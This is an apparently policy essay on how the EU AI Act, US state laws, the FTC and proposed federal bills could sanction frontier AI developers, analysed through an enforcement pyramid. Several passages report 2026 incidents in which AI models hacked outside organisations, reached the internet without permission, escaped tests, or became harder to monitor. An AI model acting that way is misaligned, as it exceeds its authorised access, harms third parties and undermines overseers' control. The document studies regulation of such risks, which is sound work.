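The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land notes. Take a company with an annual turnover of $68 billion, an illustrative figure equal to four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its maximum fine would be

3% × $68 billion = $2.04 billion

That is about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The €15 million limit matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

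Even a 5% chance of a $2.04 billion fine could deter the developer in the earlier example, because the expected fine of $102 million is slightly more than the $100 million it would gain by skipping the test. But the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and take account of any commitments the company has made, so the actual fine could be much smaller. If the developer thought it faced a 50% chance of a $150 million fine, the expected fine would be only $75 million, and the breach would still be worthwhile.

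The limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which helps fast-growing companies. If the company in the example had turned over only $8 billion the year before, the Commission could fine it at most $240 million.

Withdrawal could cost more than any fine. If the company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, those sales would bring in $13.6 billion a year, and losing them all for eight weeks would reduce its revenue by about the amount of the maximum fine. Losing one model among several would cost less, since some customers would switch to the company's other models. For a developer with many European customers, withdrawal is therefore the top of the pyramid, even though fines come later in the Act.

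The Commission also lacks a clear power to penalize a company for each day it disobeys. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting fines, but doesn't specify when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

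### How closely the powers match the pyramid

The AI Act comes much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than the American state laws do. Officials can act at every level, and some steps depend on the one below. For example, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it got from the company wasn't enough.

Escalation can also stop if the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case, then reopen it if the developer breaks them. This approach is close to Scholz's tit-for-tat.

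The Commission's power to "restrict" a model under Article 93 could supply some of the middle steps of the enforcement pyramid that California lacks. For instance, the Commission might have a developer close a hacking model to the public but let vetted security companies keep using it. But the Commission cannot make surprise visits to a developer's offices, as it can in competition cases, and the Act's penalties for model providers fall on the company, not on its executives.

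The Commission can skip steps in the enforcement pyramid. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal. Under the 2026 procedure, the Commission can also issue an urgent interim order before it has opened a case, and the order can stop a model from reaching the market. Officials need preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These powers largely answer Baldwin and Black's objection that gradual escalation is unsuitable for catastrophic risks.

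However, the interim power may not survive a court challenge. Parliament and the member states wrote the Commission's similar powers over online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself, but the power over AI models appears in a procedural regulation that the Commission adopted. A company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature hadn't granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only explains how to do so quickly. That reply is reasonable, but the first company to receive an interim order would have a strong incentive to test it in court.

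### Models that a company hasn't released

The Commission's powers are weakest over unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, because a developer's duties begin when it puts a model on the EU market, and a model may be dangerous while it is still in testing.

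According to the European Commission, the rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that never offers its models in the EU has no duties under them, even if one of its agents breaks into a European company's servers.

The Act may cover some models that a company uses only internally. Its preamble exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes, isn't essential to providing a product or service to others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably be exempt, but one that writes much of the code for the developer's commercial products might not be, because customers depend on its work.

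Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this summer's hacks. These include the Hugging Face intrusion and attacks on three organisations by Anthropic's models during tests, which Anthropic disclosed in July. The Commission's strongest argument is in Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release or use. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

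A company could answer that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models as the Act defines them, and that a prototype isn't one. The Act's research exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this doesn't help the Commission much because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, not for tests that escape from one by accident. The Commission's case over the Hugging Face intrusion therefore looks stronger with respect to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the research prototype, which did most of the hacking.

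Even if the Commission won, it couldn't remedy an unsafe test through withdrawal, because the prototype isn't on the market and Article 93 refers to withdrawing "the model", not the developer's other products. A fine could punish the developer afterwards, but to make the next test safer, the Commission would probably have to negotiate commitments, or require safeguards after evaluating a related model that was already on the market.

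The Commission has a better chance of acting on a model that is about to be released. A company must notify it within two weeks of a model passing the Act's computing-power threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, so officials may know about the model well before its launch. A finished model awaiting launch is also harder to describe as research. But to block the launch, officials need evidence of a breach, and companies that have signed the Code of Practice don't have to send their full safety report on a model until about the time they release it.

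### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Some reports, including Huxiu's summary, give August 29, but that can't be right because Euractiv had reported the requests by August 26, as had Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In the article itself, Huxiu describes August 29 as the day the Commission's Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests.

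More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. A second set of questions, about safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen didn't name them when she spoke to Euractiv. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients of the August requests, but acknowledges that the Commission hasn't published a full list.

The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. The Commission also asked what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after its release.

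The Commission's choice of recipients fits responsive regulation, since it sent formal requests to companies that had ignored gentler approaches and spared those that had cooperated. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them for months. The copyright questions went to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

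On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received further questions about the hacks. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had shared voluntarily weren't enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

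Both companies replied to the questions about the hacks, but their replies aren't public. On December 6, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the answers and, in its spokesperson's words, had "only sent requests for information". The Commission had not announced any evaluation, order or fine. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January.

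The Commission has been slow compared with California, which had sued OpenAI by mid-November. It was at some disadvantage because its powers began only after the Hugging Face intrusion and the procedural regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But it also had an early start, despite Brando Benifei's complaint about the blog post. An official quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

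### Could the Commission withdraw a leading model?

To withdraw a leading model, the Commission would have to convince judges that the danger was real, and it has few people who could gather the technical evidence. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If the Code's safety chapter covers 5 to 15 companies, as its drafters assumed, 36 staff would be about two to seven per company. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's work on the 737 MAX was similar in size to the Commission's unit.

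The AI Office can hire outside experts, which would help with a single difficult case. But the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI companies in at least the previous year, and many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. In an open letter that Uuk described in November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims. They also urged the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, including removing models from the market.

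Withdrawal would also hurt Europeans who use the model. This happened on a small scale in Italy in March 2023, when the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while more people began using tools to get around the ban.

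The Italian case suggests that a withdrawal can get results quickly and users can adapt to a short one. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Many more companies have since built products on leading models, and they would need time to test a replacement. A withdrawal would do less harm if a rival offered a similar model without the same danger. It would do more harm if all the leading models shared the danger, because the Commission would then have to withdraw several at once or explain why it had singled one out.

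Withdrawal would come too late for some models, because the Commission can't retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded. It can still tell a company to stop offering free downloads, because the Act's definition of making a model available, quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes supplying it free of charge in the course of business.

American trade pressure is another reason for caution. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology, after a delay of several days that press reports attributed to the EU's trade commissioner. President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In December, weeks after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the US government imposed an entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws. Uuk's October newsletter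 cites a New York Times report that the Commission was still undecided about stronger AI regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical consequences.

These threats haven't stopped the Commission from fining technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported billions of euros in fines on Big Tech in a single week in July. Trade pressure may also ease somewhat because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, although Trump still controls trade policy. The Commission's record makes a large fine under the AI Act believable. It is weaker evidence that the Commission would order a withdrawal, which would take a product away from European voters and businesses as well as costing an American company money.

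The Commission's big cases are also slow. Its investigation of X took two years to produce a fine. In 2009 it fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion, and the General Court annulled the decision in 2022. A frontier developer would probably have replaced its model long before a case this slow ended. A fine would still cost the company money, but withdrawing the old model would achieve little.

A narrow threat can bring quicker compliance. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act against TikTok over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards because they might be addictive. TikTok suspended them in the EU two days later. In August, 105 days after the case opened, it made a binding commitment to withdraw them permanently. TikTok had little reason to fight the threat, and the Commission little reason to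 hesitate in making it, because the rewards were a new feature that few Europeans would miss.

The closest equivalent for a frontier developer would be an order delaying a new model, or switching off one dangerous ability, while the existing models stayed available. European users wouldn't lose anything they already relied on, but the developer could lose weeks of sales to its rivals. That threat would be more credible than one to withdraw a model that millions of people were using, provided the Commission's staff could identify the danger before the launch.

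## Federal action that could remove or supply stronger sanctions

The European Commission can take an AI model off the market, but no American agency clearly has that power. Congress could create it, and could also cancel the weaker sanctions in California, New York and Illinois through preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, Congress had done neither.

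### Whether the president can override state AI laws

Congress can preempt state law expressly, as it did for medical devices. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance when a company can't obey both federal and state law or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals. A federal law may set either a minimum standard, which states can exceed, or a maximum. Only a maximum would threaten the states' existing sanctions.

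An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it can't cancel a state law. In his December 2025 order, President Trump therefore opposed state AI laws indirectly. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an agency can override state laws where Congress has given it that power. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission lacked the authority to block all state net neutrality rules. No federal agency has an obvious power to override state frontier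 AI laws.

Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats Colorado as the test case for the administration's campaign. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument wouldn't help it against SB 53, which doesn't deal with discrimination. The department doesn't appear to have sued over any of the three frontier AI laws.

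A challenger might argue that California's frontier AI law regulates business in other states. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were outside the state. A free speech challenge might do better, because in 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech. California could reply that a safety framework describes a company's own testing and security, and doesn't require it to take a position on a political controversy.

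### SB 53's clause on federal standards

SB 53 lets federal rules replace only its incident-reporting requirements. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53, so California can still impose its $1 million fine.

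In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Trump had just created the task force to coordinate federal AI policy, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as its leader. The federal deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but California could eventually use the federal rule only if officials put it in a suitable document and it covered at least the same incidents.

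### What a federal freeze would remove

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A draft House bill of June 4, 2026, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a shorter freeze. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would also face audits twice a year.

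The draft's effect on state sanctions would depend on how courts read "targeting". The likely results are:

| State sanction | Likely effect of the House draft |
|---|---|
| Fines for breaking a safety framework, in all three states | Suspended for three years |
| New York's daily fines for a missing disclosure statement | Probably suspended, since only frontier developers must file one |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Probably suspended, with federal audits instead |
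| Consumer protection suits over misleading statements | Probably still available |
| Court orders to change how a company tests its models | Uncertain |

Consumer protection and nuisance laws apply to every business, so they don't obviously target AI development. But a developer could argue that an order to redesign its tests regulates development, whichever law the order is based on. In *Geier v. Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car with no driver's airbag because federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. It did so even though Congress had written that following a federal standard was no defence to ordinary liability claims. A federal clause preserving general state law might therefore not protect California's case against OpenAI.

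A freeze would also weaken California's Unfair Competition Law, because the Attorney General could no longer sue under it by citing a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. He would have to show that the company had misled people, behaved unfairly or broken some other law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that one suit over the Hugging Face intrusion already takes the last approach, relying on California's computer crime law.

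House Democrats rejected the House draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and a safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By the end of September, according to Duball, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith thinks the Democrats' midterm victory could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

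### The White House accord

For now, federal policy on frontier safety rests mainly on a one-page promise. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

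1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack or enter other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that problems get fixed
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The internal team resembles Braithwaite's compliance group, and the board committee would make it harder for managers to suppress its findings. But Braithwaite's scheme depended on the head of the group having to tell the government when management ignored a violation. Under the accord, a report of a violation can go no further than the board. The company also writes its own controls, and no agency approves them.

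Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also said a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. They note that companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord calls for.

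The accord Trump signed belongs at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of regulatory strategies, where self-regulation depends on the threat of harsher rules. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. But on the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, which makes the threat hard to believe. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

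### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The accord may still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break public promises. Its founding law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used that law to enforce voluntary schemes before. For example, it brought cases against American businesses that falsely claimed to take part in privacy programmes agreed between the US and the EU.

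To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. This would be easier to prove against a company that claimed to honour the accord but had no outside auditor than against one with weak internal controls, since people can disagree about what "robust" means. The FTC can prove unfairness without a false statement, by showing that a practice is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. In theory, this would let the agency act before a dangerous test hurts anyone.

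The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. On October 14 the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Curi reported that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to make executives testify. The safety records and marketing together would let the agency compare what the companies did with what they told customers.

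Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. However, the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act. It normally obtains an order, by agreement or after a contested case, that requires the company to change its conduct. If the company disobeys, the agency can seek penalties of about $53,000 per violation, and each day of continued disobedience can count as a separate violation.

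A year of these daily penalties comes to only about $19 million, but the total can be far larger when a company breaks an order in many ways. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. That was about 9% of its revenue from the previous year, three times the highest percentage the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and accept outside assessments. These arrangements were much like the accord's, except that a government order required them.

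The FTC therefore has some of the middle steps that California lacks, and a severe fine above them for a company that breaks an order. This fits responsive regulation well, because the company's own conduct after the order determines whether it faces the fine. But the process can be slow, and Facebook's fine came seven years after the order. The FTC must also write its orders precisely. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a reasonable data security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order requiring "adequate" safeguards in AI tests could fail for the same reason.

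The agency's leadership is another uncertainty. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies are frightening the public to win rules that keep out smaller rivals, as Walker reported. He has also agreed that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems, according to Curi. Ferguson co-leads the Super Intelligence Force, which is also supposed to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, as Trump put it in a statement quoted in The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). An official with both jobs may hesitate to slow a leading American company.

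### Proposals to block, license or ban models

A draft bill from Senate negotiators would supply a much stronger sanction. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would place a duty of care on AI companies, requiring them to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A developer couldn't escape that duty by weakening its safety framework. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a single federal enforcer with a drastic power would replace several weak state enforcers.

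Anthropic's own bill, which Politico published on October 16, would make such a power harder to use, because the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, although the company said that wording was not precise enough and would change.

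The word "imminent" could exclude most cases in which an order would be useful. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission, nobody could have proved that a catastrophe was about to happen. The government would also bear the burden of proof, while the developer held most of the evidence.

American law on drugs and dietary supplements offers a comparison. A company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, but since 1994 the government has had to prove that a supplement is dangerous before removing it. In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant sold for weight loss, but it didn't ban ephedra until 2004, after reports of deaths. The law also allowed emergency action against an "imminent hazard", but the agency used the slower procedure to impose the ban.

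However, the government might misuse a power to block models, which is a good reason to involve a court. In February 2026 Trump imposed a severe sanction on Anthropic by ordering federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge temporarily blocked the order in March. One compromise would let an agency stop a release for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion, but require it to convince a judge before extending the block.

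A licence would shift the burden to the developer, which would have to satisfy an agency before releasing a model. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for advanced models in 2023. Their narrower Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require a developer to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced model, and to pay at least $1 million for each day it broke the rule. The developer would have to give the testers access to the model but wouldn't have to pass the tests.

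The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

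| Proposal or power | Place on the pyramids |
|---|---|
| White House accord | Base of the strategies pyramid, with publicity as the only sanction |
| House draft's audits | Near the base of the enforcement pyramid, as a way to detect breaches |
| FTC orders and penalties | Middle of the enforcement pyramid, with large fines possible for disobedience |
| Anthropic's bill | Top of the enforcement pyramid, but only in an emergency |
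| Senate draft | Top of the enforcement pyramid |
| Licensing | Top of the enforcement pyramid, if the agency can suspend or revoke licences |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Command regulation, near the top of the strategies pyramid |

The ban doesn't fit on the enforcement pyramid because a company couldn't avoid it by cooperating. It would suit people who think no safeguards could make the technology acceptable, but it would give a regulator nothing to offer a careful developer.

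### One national enforcer or several

A single national agency could gather scarce experts and see classified intelligence about threats. It could also tell developers clearly what would happen if they cooperated or refused. Developers now face California's lawsuit, the FTC's inquiry and a suit by a group of state attorneys general over the safety of OpenAI's chatbot for users, including children. Florida's attorney general has separately asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI. One enforcer might want a company to publish details of its test systems while another wants them kept secret.

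Several enforcers are harder to capture, since a company would have to win over all of them. They also protect against a change of government that leaves the national agency unwilling to act. States can try different methods, as Illinois did with audits. If each of five enforcers had a 30% chance of acting on a breach, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one acted would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

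Having five enforcers is useful against a company that hides a breach, but bad for one that reports its own. California might forgive the company but could not promise that the other four would. Scholz's tit-for-tat strategy needs a regulator that can reliably return to cooperation, and no single enforcer can guarantee this if the others are free to punish.

Congress could reduce this problem by writing one set of rules and letting several authorities enforce it. Under the federal law on children's online privacy, the FTC writes the rules and state attorneys general can also sue. They must notify the FTC and can't sue a company over violations the FTC is already pursuing against it. A similar law for frontier AI would spare developers from conflicting duties and let states act when the federal government didn't. But a federal agency that wanted to protect a company could still obstruct state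 suits by filing a weak case first.
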